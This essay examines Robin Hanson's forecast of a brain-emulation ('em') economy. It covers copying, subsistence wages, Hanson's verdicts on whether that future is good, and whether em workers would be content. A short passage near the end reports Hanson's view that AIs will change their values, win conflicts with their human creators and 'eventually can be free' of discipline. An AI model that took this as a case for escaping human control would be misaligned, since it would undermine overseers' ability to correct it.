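# The Case for a World of Brain Emulations as a Good Human Future

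## What a world of brain emulations would be like

A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls such software an "em"; older texts, including his own, call it an "upload". For more than thirty years, Hanson has studied what would happen if companies could make ems cheaply. He expects a society in which trillions of ems do nearly all the work and earn a subsistence wage, just enough to stay alive and able to work. He also thinks this would be a good future on the whole, though many of his readers disagree. Hanson set out the core economics of the scenario in an essay, *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He added the cities, careers and marriages in a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which he expanded in 2018.

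### What an em is

*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, lists three technologies that have to mature before anyone can make an em: fast and cheap computers, fast and cheap brain scanners, and good models of how brain cells work. The scanner records which cells a particular brain contains and how they connect. The models describe how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. A computer that applies these models to the scanned network should respond to sights, sounds and questions as the original brain would.

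In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, a conversation with the writer Andy Fitch, Hanson compared making an em to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can rewrite the program, which requires understanding it. She can instead write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the program unchanged without knowing how it works. Making an em is like using the emulator. Its makers would need to understand single brain cells well, but not how billions of cells together produce a legal opinion or a joke.

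Because of that ignorance, ems would be very human, and their makers could do little to redesign them. Ems would argue, get angry, fall in love and compete for status much as the originals did, and an em switched on the day after a scan would at first need convincing that it was the copy. Hanson allows only for mind tweaks, small changes comparable to the effect of a drug. In the essay he mostly sets aside the question of whether an em would feel anything, remarking that an em must act as if it feels, so many people will believe it does.

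Scott Alexander describes three differences between ems and biological humans in his *Book Review* on the blog Slate Star Codex. The first is that an em has no natural body. It needs no food and catches no diseases, and it can live in a virtual world or operate a robot. But it does need hardware, energy and cooling, which somebody has to pay for.

The second difference is speed. An em thinks faster when it runs on more hardware, and Hanson estimates that the cost rises in proportion to speed, from about a million times slower than a human to about a million times faster. His typical em runs at a thousand times human speed, so it experiences about two years and nine months in one calendar day. A robot body that felt natural to a mind that fast would be about a millimetre tall.

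The third difference, copying, matters most for the economy. Anyone with spare hardware and access to the file can make a second em with the same memories, skills and habits as the first. The two then diverge as their experiences differ. The new em needs no childhood or training and can start work at once.

### How copying drives wages down

Hanson makes the wage argument using the example of an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind either way whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her spouse, job and possessions, and the copy would start with none of these. Hanson supposes that she might agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living, meaning better than never having existed. Whether it would depends largely on what it could earn.

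Suppose, to use invented figures, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year. The hardware for one em costs $40,000 and lasts five years, and a lender will advance the money in return for $10,000 a year for those five years. Energy and cooling cost another $6,000 a year. An em who earned $16,000 a year would break even, so that is the subsistence wage. Our lawyer would call a copy's life worth living only if the copy earned $4,000 a year more than that, so her minimum is $20,000.

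At a wage of $100,000, making the first copy is an easy decision. The copy borrows the price of its hardware, pays its bills and keeps $84,000, when $4,000 would have been enough. Nobody needs savings to start, because the copy's earnings repay the loan and give the lender a profit. The same reasoning applies to the second copy and the hundredth, but each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage a little. Another copy still makes sense at $60,000 and at $25,000, but copying stops at $20,000. By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, a large share of them copies of one woman, and many of the earlier lawyers have lost their jobs.

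A second em, just as capable, would be satisfied with $1,000 a year beyond her costs, so her minimum is $17,000. Her copies can take work at $19,000 and then at $18,000, wages too low for the first lawyer's copies. The wage settles at $17,000, the lowest that any capable copy accepts. Thousands of other lawyers may find the idea repugnant and refuse to make copies, but the wage still falls because other people's copies fill the jobs.

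The argument requires that there be enough willing ems that they cannot conspire to keep their pay high, and that no government forcibly stop the copying. Hanson expects the process to be uneven. Early ems with clumsy bodies would threaten programmers before janitors. A large family of near-identical minds might do well in trades like contract law, where customers value a known reputation, but badly in trades that depend on originality. If no em knew a trade, investors could pay to train one and then sell the labour of many copies, much as a software company recovers the cost of writing a program.

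Wages could stop falling at what Hanson calls a limit of values, when hardly any capable em thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. Otherwise they would fall to the limit of subsistence, where an em with any less to live on would work so much worse that it could not earn even its reduced living costs. He expects the second, because selection would favour people who value life even when it is hard. Cheaper hardware would lower the subsistence wage itself. If the price of the hardware in the example halved, the repayments would drop to $5,000 and the subsistence wage to $11,000, and competition would then push pay down too.

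In the book, Hanson gives a somewhat looser estimate. Once 1,000 people have been scanned to make ems that compete for jobs, and 1,000 useful mind tweaks exist, he expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In the example, wages could then be as high as $64,000. Pay would differ little between occupations. Total income would still grow, because the number of workers would rise faster than wages fell.

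### The em world

The rest of the book tries to describe the society around that labour market. Hanson assumes strong competition and light regulation, and he describes the em world after it has settled down because he thinks the transition is harder to predict. He then applies textbook results from economics, physics and psychology to many topics, including how much ems would swear. He told Fitch that most of these details stand alone, so a reader can reject some of them and still accept the rest.

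Nearly everyone would descend from a very small number of people. Employers who can copy the best worker in a field have little use for the second best, and Hanson expects the copies of a few hundred people, perhaps a thousand, to do most of the work. He calls all the copies of one person a clan. According to Reason, a clan might have billions or even trillions of members. The first people scanned would be at the peak of their careers, and the scan would probably destroy their brains. Later scans would be of young people, who adapt better. By present standards, ems would be about as exceptional as Olympic gold medallists and heads of state.

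The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Hanson's baseline is that the em economy would double every month or faster, mainly because workers are slow to produce today, whereas an em needs only hardware, which factories could make as quickly as they make other machines. He bases this estimate on how long present-day factories and machine shops take to produce equipment equivalent to their own, which is about one to three months, and he expects innovation to shorten that time. He also extends the historical pattern in which farming societies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial societies faster still. After two years of monthly doubling, an economy would be nearly 17 million times its starting size.

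Short-lived copies would do most of the work. Hanson calls such a copy a "spur", an em that starts at the beginning of a task or a working day and ends or retires when the work is finished. Alexander gives the example of a surgeon whose state is saved after a good night's sleep. A copy run from that state operates until it begins to tire, finishes the patient on the table and ends. A fresh copy from the same saved state then takes the next patient, so every patient gets a rested surgeon and no copy has to sleep.

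Hanson thinks that short-lived copies would cut labour costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever each copy learned would be lost. Many would last about an hour of their own time. He bases that figure on research on mental fatigue, in which performance drops by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work and recovers ten times as fast during rest. He expects ems to regard the end of such a copy as a stretch of experience they choose not to remember, rather than as death. In the 1994 essay, he compared it to being too drunk to remember a party.

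The em world would look harsh from outside. Most ems would live in a few dense and very hot cities, with cooling pipes taking up about half the volume. They might work twelve hours of each day as they experience it. But few would often look at the machinery. They would work in virtual offices and spend their leisure in virtual places of great comfort and beauty, and their poverty would not bring hunger, dirt, sickness or physical pain. Most working ems would be near the age at which productivity peaks, which Hanson puts at 50 or more years of experience. Within a few centuries of experience an em would grow too inflexible to compete with younger ones, and it could then retire by slowing down. In Alexander's example, a year at normal speed costs $100, so an em with $10 in savings can run at a thousandth of that speed for ten cents a year, which a bond paying one per cent covers indefinitely.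 The em would experience about one week every twenty years.

Biological humans could not compete with ems for wages, so they would live on what they owned. Those who started with shares, land or other capital would see it grow along with the em economy, and biological humans as a group would get rich quickly even as their share of all wealth shrank. Those without capital would depend on other people's generosity. In 1994 Hanson advised readers to diversify their assets and look for ways to sell a fraction of their future wages in exchange for investments. He compares biological humans in this world to today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob or kill, though people disagree about how reassuring that comparison is.

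Hanson suggests that this era would last only a year or two of calendar time before a new and even stranger one took over. An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience that as one or two thousand years, long enough for the era to have its own history of wars, fashions and religions.

### Which comes first

The scenario assumes that ems arrive before human-level artificial intelligence. If ordinary software could draft contracts as well as a person and more cheaply, nobody would lend money to copy a lawyer. Hanson states the assumption in the 1994 essay, in a section headed "If A.I. Is Hard", and in the book he supposes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems appear. According to Alexander, part of Hanson's evidence was an informal survey of AI researchers, who typically told him that their own specialities had come 5 to 10 per cent of the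 way to human ability in twenty years.

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that ems would take back many jobs that had already gone to software, since both would then run on the same hardware. He gave the book an 80 per cent chance of proving a useful guide. According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, a question-and-answer page, Hanson still expected ems to arrive before other forms of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as of 2024, while many researchers expected AGI before 2050 or even 2030.

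Emulation remains far from human scale. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found complete wiring maps only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest detailed maps of mouse and human brain covered about a cubic millimetre each. The report estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on emulation. In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, said it had connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company hoped to emulate a mouse within two years and eventually a human. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) reviewed later fly demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map gives the number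 of connections between two neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it or how the neurons themselves respond, so modellers have to estimate or guess those values.

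## What Hanson claims for this world, and the argument behind it

Hanson has written much more about what the em world would be like than about whether anyone should want it. He gave his two clearest verdicts when pressed online, once on the discussion forum LessWrong and once on a colleague's blog. Both are favourable, but they are narrower than they look because each time he changed the question before answering it.

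### The answers he gave when pressed

The LessWrong exchange grew out of an argument with Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI who disliked the future Hanson was forecasting. A participant asked whether Hanson saw his "malthusian upload future" as something to work towards or avoid. (In a Malthusian society, the population grows until incomes fall to subsistence.) Hanson answered that whether he favours anything depends on the alternative, and the questioner offered life as it is now as the alternative.

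Hanson objected that nobody faces that choice. He instead compared a future in which humanity carries on as it has and ems never arrive with one in which ems arrive as he envisions. The second future, he wrote, would add "trillions of ems with lives worth living" to billions of biological humans, whose quality of life would be much the same in both. He said this sounded good to him.

This comparison is easy to accept, because biological humans live about as well in either future and everyone added has a life worth living. The questioner replied that he had meant a comparison of two situations at different times, not a choice between them. Hanson did not say whether an em's life is as good as ours, which he would have had to do to answer that question.

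In an Econlib post on 13 June 2016, Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason University, asked Hanson to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). Hanson replied in the comments the same day, but the things he rated differed slightly from those Caplan had listed.

| What Caplan asked about | What Hanson scored | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Earth as it currently exists | Humans continue without any AI until they naturally go extinct | 2 |
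| The age of em as the book describes it | Humanity reaches the em stage and so has a decent chance of continuing further | 5 |
| The age of em if it ends in human extinction within one calendar year | Humanity reaches the em stage, and biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

Caplan's mention of extinction suggested to Hanson that Caplan wanted "an integral over the value of the entire future", meaning the total value of every moment from now on. Hanson found "hell" hard to interpret without knowing how many people suffer it and for how long, so he instead took 0 as the worst case and 10 as the best.

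Read this way, the 2 is a grade for a future in which humanity never builds any form of AI and eventually dies out, not for present-day life, which Hanson never scored.

Hanson's score of 5 covers both the em era and whatever might follow it, and his answer doesn't show how much of the score comes from each. As an invented example, suppose that points add up from zero. An em era worth 4, followed by an even chance of later ages worth 2, would total 5. So would an em era worth nothing, followed by an even chance of the best possible future, worth 10. Someone could therefore give Hanson's score while considering the em era splendid, mediocre or merely a stage to get through.

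The gaps between the scores are more informative. Reaching the em stage adds three points, thirty times the tenth of a point lost if biological humans die out a year later. By the same scoring, a future with ems and no biological humans, at 4.9, is far better than one in which biological humans continue alone until they go extinct. This is the strongest thing Hanson has said in favour of the em world, and it appalled Caplan. Hanson replied in the comments at Econlib that a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm" if the total value of the future is huge, which he believes it is.

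In both exchanges, Hanson compared the em world with a future that has no ems and, in the exchange with Caplan, no AI at all. He did not compare it with an em world where governments limit copying, or with a world where another form of AI arrives and treats people well. Half of his scale lies above the em world, so he evidently thinks much better futures are possible.

### What he declines to claim

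Hanson began his answer to Caplan by saying that he presents himself in the book "as an expert on facts, not on values", so his own values should have no bearing on its quality. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, an Overcoming Bias post replying to Scott Alexander's review, he claimed less expertise on how likely it is that ems come first and how valuable the resulting civilisation would be. He added that he was offering no long-term assurances and that it is quite reasonable to worry about what we will lose.

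Hanson is noncommittal in the book too. In the chapter *Choices*, he says that whether the scenario is good or bad depends on the criteria. Many people, he observes, hardly care about the distant future, so for them the em era counts as zero however it turns out. Others care mainly about the very distant future, so for them the era matters through its influence on later ages, which he leaves outside the book's scope. The chapter therefore evaluates the em era by itself, whereas the scores he gave Caplan also cover everything that comes after, so the 5 is not the book's conclusion.

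Hanson cites a survey by Bain and colleagues (2013) on how people usually judge distant futures, in which people evaluated possible versions of 2050. The respondents cared mostly about how honest, warm and friendly future people would be, and only a little about population, pleasure, wealth, poverty or freedom. Hanson suspects that people think about the far future abstractly, and that abstract thinking helps them make a good impression by showing respect for moral norms. The survey is a problem for any argument that relies on large numbers of worthwhile lives, because the respondents cared little about population.

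Hanson's most careful statement compares people who reject the em world with parents who disown a child. *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes it at length. Hanson writes that parents who want to disown a son for refusing to fight in a war should first study his life and consider whether patriotism really is one of their core values or just an opinion they picked up. He asks readers to look at the em era in the same spirit, from the point of view of its typical residents. If some readers do so and still want to disown their descendants, he "cannot confidently say" they are wrong.

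Hanson also doubts that approval or disapproval can change much. On LessWrong he wrote that people overestimate their influence over such large and distant matters. They might make an em world arrive a bit sooner or through a more stable transition, but they "don't get to choose between very different outcomes", such as ems, other AI or neither. He said his main aim was to predict what would happen under light regulation, which is the usual starting point for working out a regulation's effects. He had also told Armstrong that the analysis could help Armstrong find policies to push the future in the direction Armstrong preferred. A participant noted that this seemed to conflict with Hanson's claim, a day earlier, that nobody could do much. Hanson answered that even a small influence is worth using well.

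Some people on the forum doubted Hanson's detachment. One commenter thought that his blog posts, read literally, had already called the scenario desirable. The commenter wondered whether this was "sour grapes", meaning that Hanson had decided the future was inevitable and then persuaded himself that he had wanted it all along. Another participant had no objection to the research but felt that Hanson sometimes presented it in ways that made the default outcome look more attractive.

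Nothing Hanson wrote can rule out the suspicion that he talked himself into loving a future he sees as inevitable. But if he had, he would probably give it more than half marks. And whatever his motives, his reasons could still be good or bad.

Since 2023, Hanson has applied much of the same thinking to AI in general. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an April 2023 Quillette essay excerpted by Panickssery (2023), he attributed part of the public's unease to "prejudice" against "the very idea of a metal mind". In *AI is Acceleration*, a February 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, he still expected wages to return to subsistence once people can multiply AIs "(and ems)" very fast, and he advised workers to insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs. He also expected AIs to change their values and win conflicts with their human ancestors, as descendants always have. He argued that ancestors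 could prevent this only with unprecedented powers over their descendants.

Hanson went further in *Beware Othering AIs* (Overcoming Bias, September 2026), where he compared AIs to children who are still absorbing our culture. They may need discipline now, he wrote, but "eventually they can be free". In these posts he repeats the wage forecast and strengthens the claim about descendants, but he doesn't revise the 2016 scores or add anything about how good an em's life would be.

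### The argument in five premises

Hanson's remarks fit together into an argument, though he made them in different places and for different purposes:

1. Ems are people, and they are humanity's descendants.
2. Most of their lives are worth living.
3. Adding lives worth living makes a future better.
4. Biological humans need not lose much when ems arrive.
5. Most of the reluctance that remains is attachment to a familiar way of life.

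The conclusion is that a future with the em world is better than one where humanity continues without ems or any other AI until it dies out. The numbering of the premises and the logical links between them are a reconstruction. Some premises are close to Hanson's own words, and others are claims his argument needs but he has not quite stated.

Hanson calls ems our descendants. On the book's website, he writes that the book shows "how strange your descendants may be", and adds that ems are no stranger than we would appear to our own ancestors. In the Overcoming Bias post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he defends the word and says he means it literally. He uses it for any later thing that inherits features from an earlier one and tends to pass them on, whether through DNA or culture, and he applies it to AIs and even novels. The post does not discuss ems, but an em starts with all the memories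 and habits of a particular person, so it would qualify far more easily than a novel.

The claim that ems are people with experiences of their own is mostly a reconstruction of Hanson's view. He set the matter aside in 1994, and Caplan complained in a review at Econlib that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". In a later summary, Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan argued that the whole analysis tacitly assumes that "ems are just as human as you or me". He thought an author who was really undecided would have given roughly half the book to the lives of biological humans.

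Caplan's complaint is a stronger objection to Hanson's evaluation of the em world than to his forecast. Wages fall in the same way whether ems feel anything or only behave as if they do, but there can be trillions of lives worth living only if ems are conscious. Hanson's case for the em world therefore assumes that they are, though he wrote in *AI is Acceleration* that we have "almost no data" about which physical systems are conscious.

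Hanson himself uses the phrase "lives worth living", but in two ways. In the LessWrong comment, he says that the lives are worth living. In the passage about disowning descendants, he writes of "far more creatures who consider their lives worth living", and on the book's website he says that to most ems "it seems good to be an em". The claim about how ems see their lives is easier to defend, since selection would favour ems who are glad to exist, but his argument depends on their lives actually being worth living. Anyone who thinks that a person can be wrong about how well their own life is going will want a reason to believe that these ems are right.

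Hanson says only that adding worthwhile lives "sounds good" to him, and he does not state as a general principle that it makes a future better. The LessWrong comparison requires only a weak assumption, because the extra lives leave nobody worse off. His scores require a stronger one. To rank a world without biological humans above one in which they continue alone, he has to let gains to ems outweigh the loss of everyone else. Total utilitarianism is one view that would allow this, but he never says that he holds it, and an "integral" over the whole future could add up something other than welfare. When Armstrong said he would rather past lives had been better than that there had been more of them, Hanson acknowledged that they might differ on how to trade the number and length of lives against their quality.

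Hanson assumes in the LessWrong comment that biological humans live about as well with ems as without them, and he expects them to prosper as owners of capital. Bostrom, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, instead imagines most biological humans as idle and very poor, living on meagre savings or state subsidies amid technology they cannot afford. The reading group's organiser thought this possible but not especially likely, and wrote that biological humans would do quite well if they had some investments, nobody took too much of their property, and their own numbers did not grow too fast.

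Each of those conditions could fail. If any did, Hanson's own ranking would hardly change, because even the death of every biological human lowers his score by only a tenth of a point. The premise matters to people who care more than he does about what happens to biological humans, which probably includes most readers.

Hanson also relies on the claim that an em civilisation would be "far better able to prevent the extinction of Earth civilization", and his score of 5 includes a decent chance of continuing further. A reader who doubts that em lives are especially good could still agree with his ranking if ems made civilisation more likely to survive and what came later was worth having. But whether ems would make survival more likely is a factual question, and in these exchanges Hanson asserts that they would without explaining why.

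The remaining premise, about attachment to the familiar, also draws on Hanson's words. He told Armstrong that Armstrong most wanted to stop change enough for "people very much like you" to stay dominant. He attributed Alexander's dislike of the em world to the values of our forager ancestors, who in Hanson's account prized leisure over work. He also points out that foragers who lived beside farmers often despised their way of life, and that farmers later said much the same about industry. Our distaste for the em world could be another example of this pattern.

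Hanson does not claim that attachment explains most of the opposition. "Most" is a reconstruction, and it is stronger than what he wrote, since he allows that people who reject the em world may be staying true to their core values. Unlike the other four premises, this one gives no reason to think that the em world would be good. It is meant to weaken the feeling that the world must be bad, which works only if the feeling has no better source, such as a well-founded doubt about whether em lives would go well.

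## Whether emulated workers would be content

Hanson's argument depends on most em lives being worth living, meaning that they contain more good than bad for the ems themselves. People who argue about this often confuse four questions about, for example, an em who keeps accounts for a subsistence wage: whether she wants to go on living, whether she is satisfied with her life and would rate it highly if asked, whether she feels good from hour to hour, and whether her life goes well for her, which is what "welfare" means.

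People who enjoy their lives usually also want to go on living, feel satisfied, and have lives that go well, but a person can have some of these without the others. A man who dislikes nearly every day may still dread dying. A mountaineer may be cold and frightened for most of a climb and look back on it with deep satisfaction. A husband whose wife secretly despises him may feel good and call himself satisfied, yet many people would deny that his life is going well. Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Some identify it with good feeling, some identify it with getting what one wants, and others think it includes things such as friendship and knowledge. The disagreement matters because Hanson's main argument bears most directly on what ems would want.

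### Why selection might favour contented workers

The wage argument implies that copies of people who value life even when it is hard would soon do most of the work. Hanson thought in 1994 that investors would speed this up by looking for people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because copies of such people would be the most likely to repay their loans.

The argument is stronger for ems than for ordinary parents, who must guess what their child will be like and how it will live. An em who is already a copy living on the going wage knows both about any copy she might make. If she finds the life miserable, she can refuse to make more copies, and families with happier members will outgrow hers.

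Hanson did not expect ems to become as poor as possible. In the long run, selection would favour families that earned the best return on their investments, including investments in leisure. These families would give up "frills" that added nothing to productivity but keep whatever improved their work enough to cover its cost. Contentment would therefore persist if contented people work better. Bostrom, in the chapter that *Superintelligence 18* summarises, thought it unclear whether ems would be happy working all the time. His considerations include probable selection for people who like work, the absence of injuries, and whether happiness helps people work harder.

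### What em poverty would lack

Hanson also points to the conditions of em life, which would be free of hunger, pain, dirt and sickness. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes in his Econlib review, Hanson says that poor ems need not suffer exhaustion or sudden unexpected death either. Automation would leave them jobs that were at least modestly challenging, and they could have excellent entertainment in their free time. Because most ems would be poor, poverty would not carry the low status it does where most people are rich.

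Caplan had made a related point in a 2009 Econlib post about a distant future in which biological humans have multiplied until they live at subsistence. Raising a child would be very expensive, but art, entertainment and virtual reality could be cheap, so anyone willing to go without a child could afford a great deal of fun. An em could likewise go without making a copy. But Caplan granted that people who made this choice would become a small fraction of the population. Among ems that would happen much faster, so the typical em would be one who had spent the money on copies.

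Some participants in the *Superintelligence* reading group doubted that comfort would help much. One thought the benefit of escaping hunger and cold would soon level off, and that ems who cared about beautiful surroundings would lose out to ems who ignored them and focused on the job. Hanson agreed that the surroundings could not be too distracting but thought they could still be luxurious. Another participant suggested people need something to be enthusiastic about more than they need luxury, which would suit ems chosen for their love of work.

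Leisure would also be scarcer than Hanson's description suggests. Copies that end after an hour would do most of the work and would have no free time to enjoy the entertainment, so most of the hours ems experienced would be working hours. Whether ems felt good would therefore depend mainly on how the work felt, and being free from hunger would not make a task like reading contracts pleasant.

The point about shame is plausible for comparisons with neighbours. Biological humans would be rich, but an em thinking a thousand times faster would rarely deal with them. Her own past might trouble her more. A copy of someone scanned in mid-career would remember a home, possessions and perhaps a spouse, and would have none of them. Many copies would also want children. In 1994 Hanson called this perhaps the hardest desire to change, yet early ems could not have children, and later ones would find them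 a poor investment. Unless selection had favoured people who never wanted children, many ems would have to live with the disappointment.

### What is known about poor people's lives

Hanson also points out in the book that near-subsistence wages have been the usual condition of life for almost all animals, for almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and for a billion people today. He repeated the comparison on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show. Caplan found it no comfort. He wrote that parents who learned that their child would earn a subsistence wage would feel worse on hearing that almost every animal had shared this fate.

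Caplan is right that the comparison is not soothing, but it can still be evidence. If most poor people in history had lives worth living, then low wages alone would not make em lives bad. Hanson defended this view of the past in "Poor Folks Do Smile", a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias. "Lives of continuous torture, where they'd rather be dead, were rare", he wrote, and he asked why so many rich people were horrified by a vast future of poor people. A reply under the post, probably Hanson's own, argues that it would be better if today's poor were rich, but that this doesn't mean it would be better if they had never existed, because on average their lives are good overall.

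Several readers objected. One pointed out that thousands of people starve to death every day and hundreds of millions are malnourished, so anyone who imagines a poor future from the present world will naturally picture suffering. This objection works better against Hanson's view of the past than against his view of ems, who would not go hungry. Another reader thought he should have asked how many poor people would prefer never to have been born. This reader has a point, because preferring not to die shows only that someone wants to go on living, and a life can hold more bad than good without being continuous torture.

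Surveys give some idea of how satisfied poor people are. According to Slate Star Codex's *The Price Of Glee In China* (2016), countries in general do not become happier as they become richer, which is called Easterlin's paradox. The economist Richard Easterlin and his colleagues confirmed this with data from 37 countries over 30 years, including some that had grown spectacularly. Other researchers dispute the paradox and find that happiness rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount of happiness. Happiness also varies greatly by region, with Latin American countries tending to be poor but happy and Eastern European countries richer but sadder.

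The dispute matters for ems. In the earlier example, competition cut a contract lawyer's pay from $100,000 to $17,000. If happiness follows the logarithm of income, that cut would reduce her happiness as much as halving her pay two and a half times. If Easterlin is right, and the reason is that people mainly compare themselves with one another, a fall shared by everyone might reduce happiness much less. But he studied countries that were mostly getting richer, not countries whose people sank to subsistence.

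Other evidence is less favourable to Hanson. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that people living in poverty do not share some outsiders' romantic view of it. *Life is Getting Better* (2009), by the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven, argues that modern societies have improved on earlier ones, judged by how long and how happily their members live. Both findings suggest that poverty makes life worse, but neither shows whether it makes the bad in a life outweigh the good. Satisfaction scores cannot settle that either, because someone who rates her life at three out of ten is only comparing it with the best and worst lives she can imagine.

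A more recent survey addresses the question more directly. In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026) asked 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to imagine a drug that would lengthen their lives. In one version, paying for it would put their household in poverty, by national standards, for the rest of their lives. In another, it would halve their household's income. The scenarios varied in how long respondents had left to live and how many years the drug would add. From the answers, the researchers estimated that losing a year of life is about as bad as spending 1.33 years in poverty, with a plausible range of one to two years. Showing people pictures of the lower standard of living did not change the result much.

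These figures imply a value for a year in poverty. If a year outside poverty is worth 1, a year of being dead is worth 0, and 1.33 years in poverty are as bad as one lost year, then each poor year loses 0.75 and is worth 0.25. The plausible range runs from nearly zero to 0.5. This would support Hanson's argument, since even a small positive value adds up over trillions of lives. However, Decerf and colleagues assume that a year in poverty is never worse than being dead, so their estimate cannot show that poor lives are worth more than zero. They concede that some destitute people may be worse off than if they were dead. The survey also measures what people would give up to stay alive, not how they would feel once they were poor.

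### Ems who love life and are unhappy

Armstrong's argument about "unhappy life-loving uploads" is that competition would favour ems who want to live, and an em can want to live without being happy.

In the earlier example, one contract lawyer's copies took over the market because she accepted less pay than her rival. She may have done so because she enjoys life on very little, because she feels low most of the day but cannot bear the thought of not existing, or because she does not care how her copies feel. If all three kinds of lawyer did equally good work, clients would have no reason to prefer the happy one.

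An em might not care what happens to her copies, which undermines the idea that ems would choose copying with full knowledge of what it is like. A participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group thought that many people today would let others copy them with almost no assurances about what happened to the copies, because they would not identify with them. Each copy would have the same attitude, so it could be miserable and still agree to be copied again, and the number of copies would keep growing however they felt.

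Hanson's side can reasonably reply that very unhappy people usually work badly. In 1994 he expected that an em with no connection to the world would go mad or attempt suicide, and such an em would get little work done. Competition should therefore weed out extreme misery, but it might do little about milder unhappiness. An anxious perfectionist may check a contract more carefully than a cheerful colleague, and if enjoyment reduced output even slightly, competition would select against it.

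Evolution selected biological humans to love life, so if selection made an em's gladness worthless as evidence, ours would be worthless too. But we can also judge our lives by other evidence, such as how particular hours feel, and we could judge ems' lives the same way. Since their makers could not redesign them much, ems would still respond to rest, company, interesting work and failure as people do now. How people feel when they work long hours at jobs they chose is therefore a better guide to em happiness than whether ems would say they were glad to exist. Nearly all ems in a population selected for wanting to live would say so, whether they were happy or not.

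Cheerful behaviour would also prove little, because an em that depended on clients would have good reason to seem cheerful. In a passage Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson suggests that visible happiness serves partly to convince our associates that we care about their approval. Caplan replied that social pressure distorts what people say about their choices more than what they say about their happiness. If he is right, it would be more useful to ask an em how the last hour felt than whether it was glad to have been made. A further question is whether it would rather have skipped that hour, with everything else unchanged. Armstrong worries about ems that want centuries more life but would have skipped most of their hours. If most ems were like that, adding trillions of them would make matters worse.

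### Selection and adaptation

Many people distrust satisfaction that comes from getting used to deprivation. A labourer whose family could not afford to send him to school may stop wanting an education and say he is content, even though his life has not improved.

An em whose contentment came from selection would differ from one whom poverty had taught to want less. Suppose a woman preferred twelve hours of work to a holiday long before anyone scanned her brain. Her copies would share that preference without having given up any greater ambition, so the em world would not have broken their spirit.

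In practice, the two kinds of contentment would mix. Hanson expects investors to look for people with pliable values, who adapt easily, as well as people with extreme ones. Copies of successful people would also have to get used to living without things they remember. So some of the ems' contentment, particularly in the early years, would come from adapting to their circumstances, as the labourer's does.

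Adaptation is not always a loss, however. An article at Econlib on attitudes to population growth argues that people get used to rising standards of living, so a traveller with a high income will almost certainly find the poor more disturbing than the poor find one another. Readers who recoil from em life may likewise be judging it by the standard of living they are used to. Adaptation would make an em better off if her hours became pleasant again after a hard start, but not if she had only stopped hoping for anything better. If welfare requires friendship, children or freedom, as some think, even lifelong contentment would not be enough for an em who had none of these.

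### Pain and docility

The argument so far assumes that ems could refuse a bad bargain, which Caplan doubts. In his review, he asks why ems' creators would not threaten them with hunger, pain and sudden death, and adds that the best way to make such threats credible is to carry them out.

In his book, Hanson noted that employers today almost never hurt their workers. He took this as a sign that pain is a poor motivator in advanced industrial jobs and would rarely be useful with ems. Caplan answered that employers refrain because a free worker would quit. Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany used pain freely on slave labourers, who could not quit. Even Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed to build a bomb, and Caplan thinks that fear motivated them powerfully.

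The scientists are an awkward case for Hanson, since few jobs demand more skill. But the example does not show that fear got better work out of them than good pay would have. Slavery also would not save an owner much in wages. In the contract lawyer example, competition leaves a free em only $1,000 a year beyond the cost of running her, so an owner who paid her nothing would gain $1,000 a year but have to supervise someone who wanted to escape. The greater temptation would be to force more work out of the same hardware. Hanson told one of Caplan's readers that ems cost money whether or not anyone pays them, and that owning something does not guarantee control of it, citing shareholders who often have little control over the firms they own.

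Hanson also rejects the comparison between poverty and slavery. He wrote in the reading group's discussion that most people in history were poor, but that an ordinary poor person did not live like a slave. A participant answered that the poor must also do work they hate to survive, and that slaves in many societies had better housing than many poor people have today. Hanson replied that most poor people in history did not work for an employer.

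In his 1994 essay, Hanson warned that an em who lost a single copy to thieves might end up with millions of copies enslaved and tortured in secret, and that the torture would leave no physical trace. He thought ems might be somewhat paranoid about security as a result. He also wrote that if torture were an effective way to change an em's values, someone would probably use it, although he suspected that human values were varied enough to make this unnecessary. His point about skilled work doesn't settle how often torture would happen, which would depend on whether ems had legal rights and could protect their files.

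Caplan also predicts that owners would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who are content to serve without complaint. In a later Econlib post (2016), he argued that if owners did this and treated the copies as slaves, at least 90 per cent of the book's details would be wrong. But this prediction weakens his argument about pain, because an owner has little reason to hurt workers who already obey. It also supports Hanson's claim that ems would be satisfied, though it leaves open whether such narrow lives would go well. Caplan ended his review by hoping that the age of em comes, since such docile ems would pose no serious threat to humanity.

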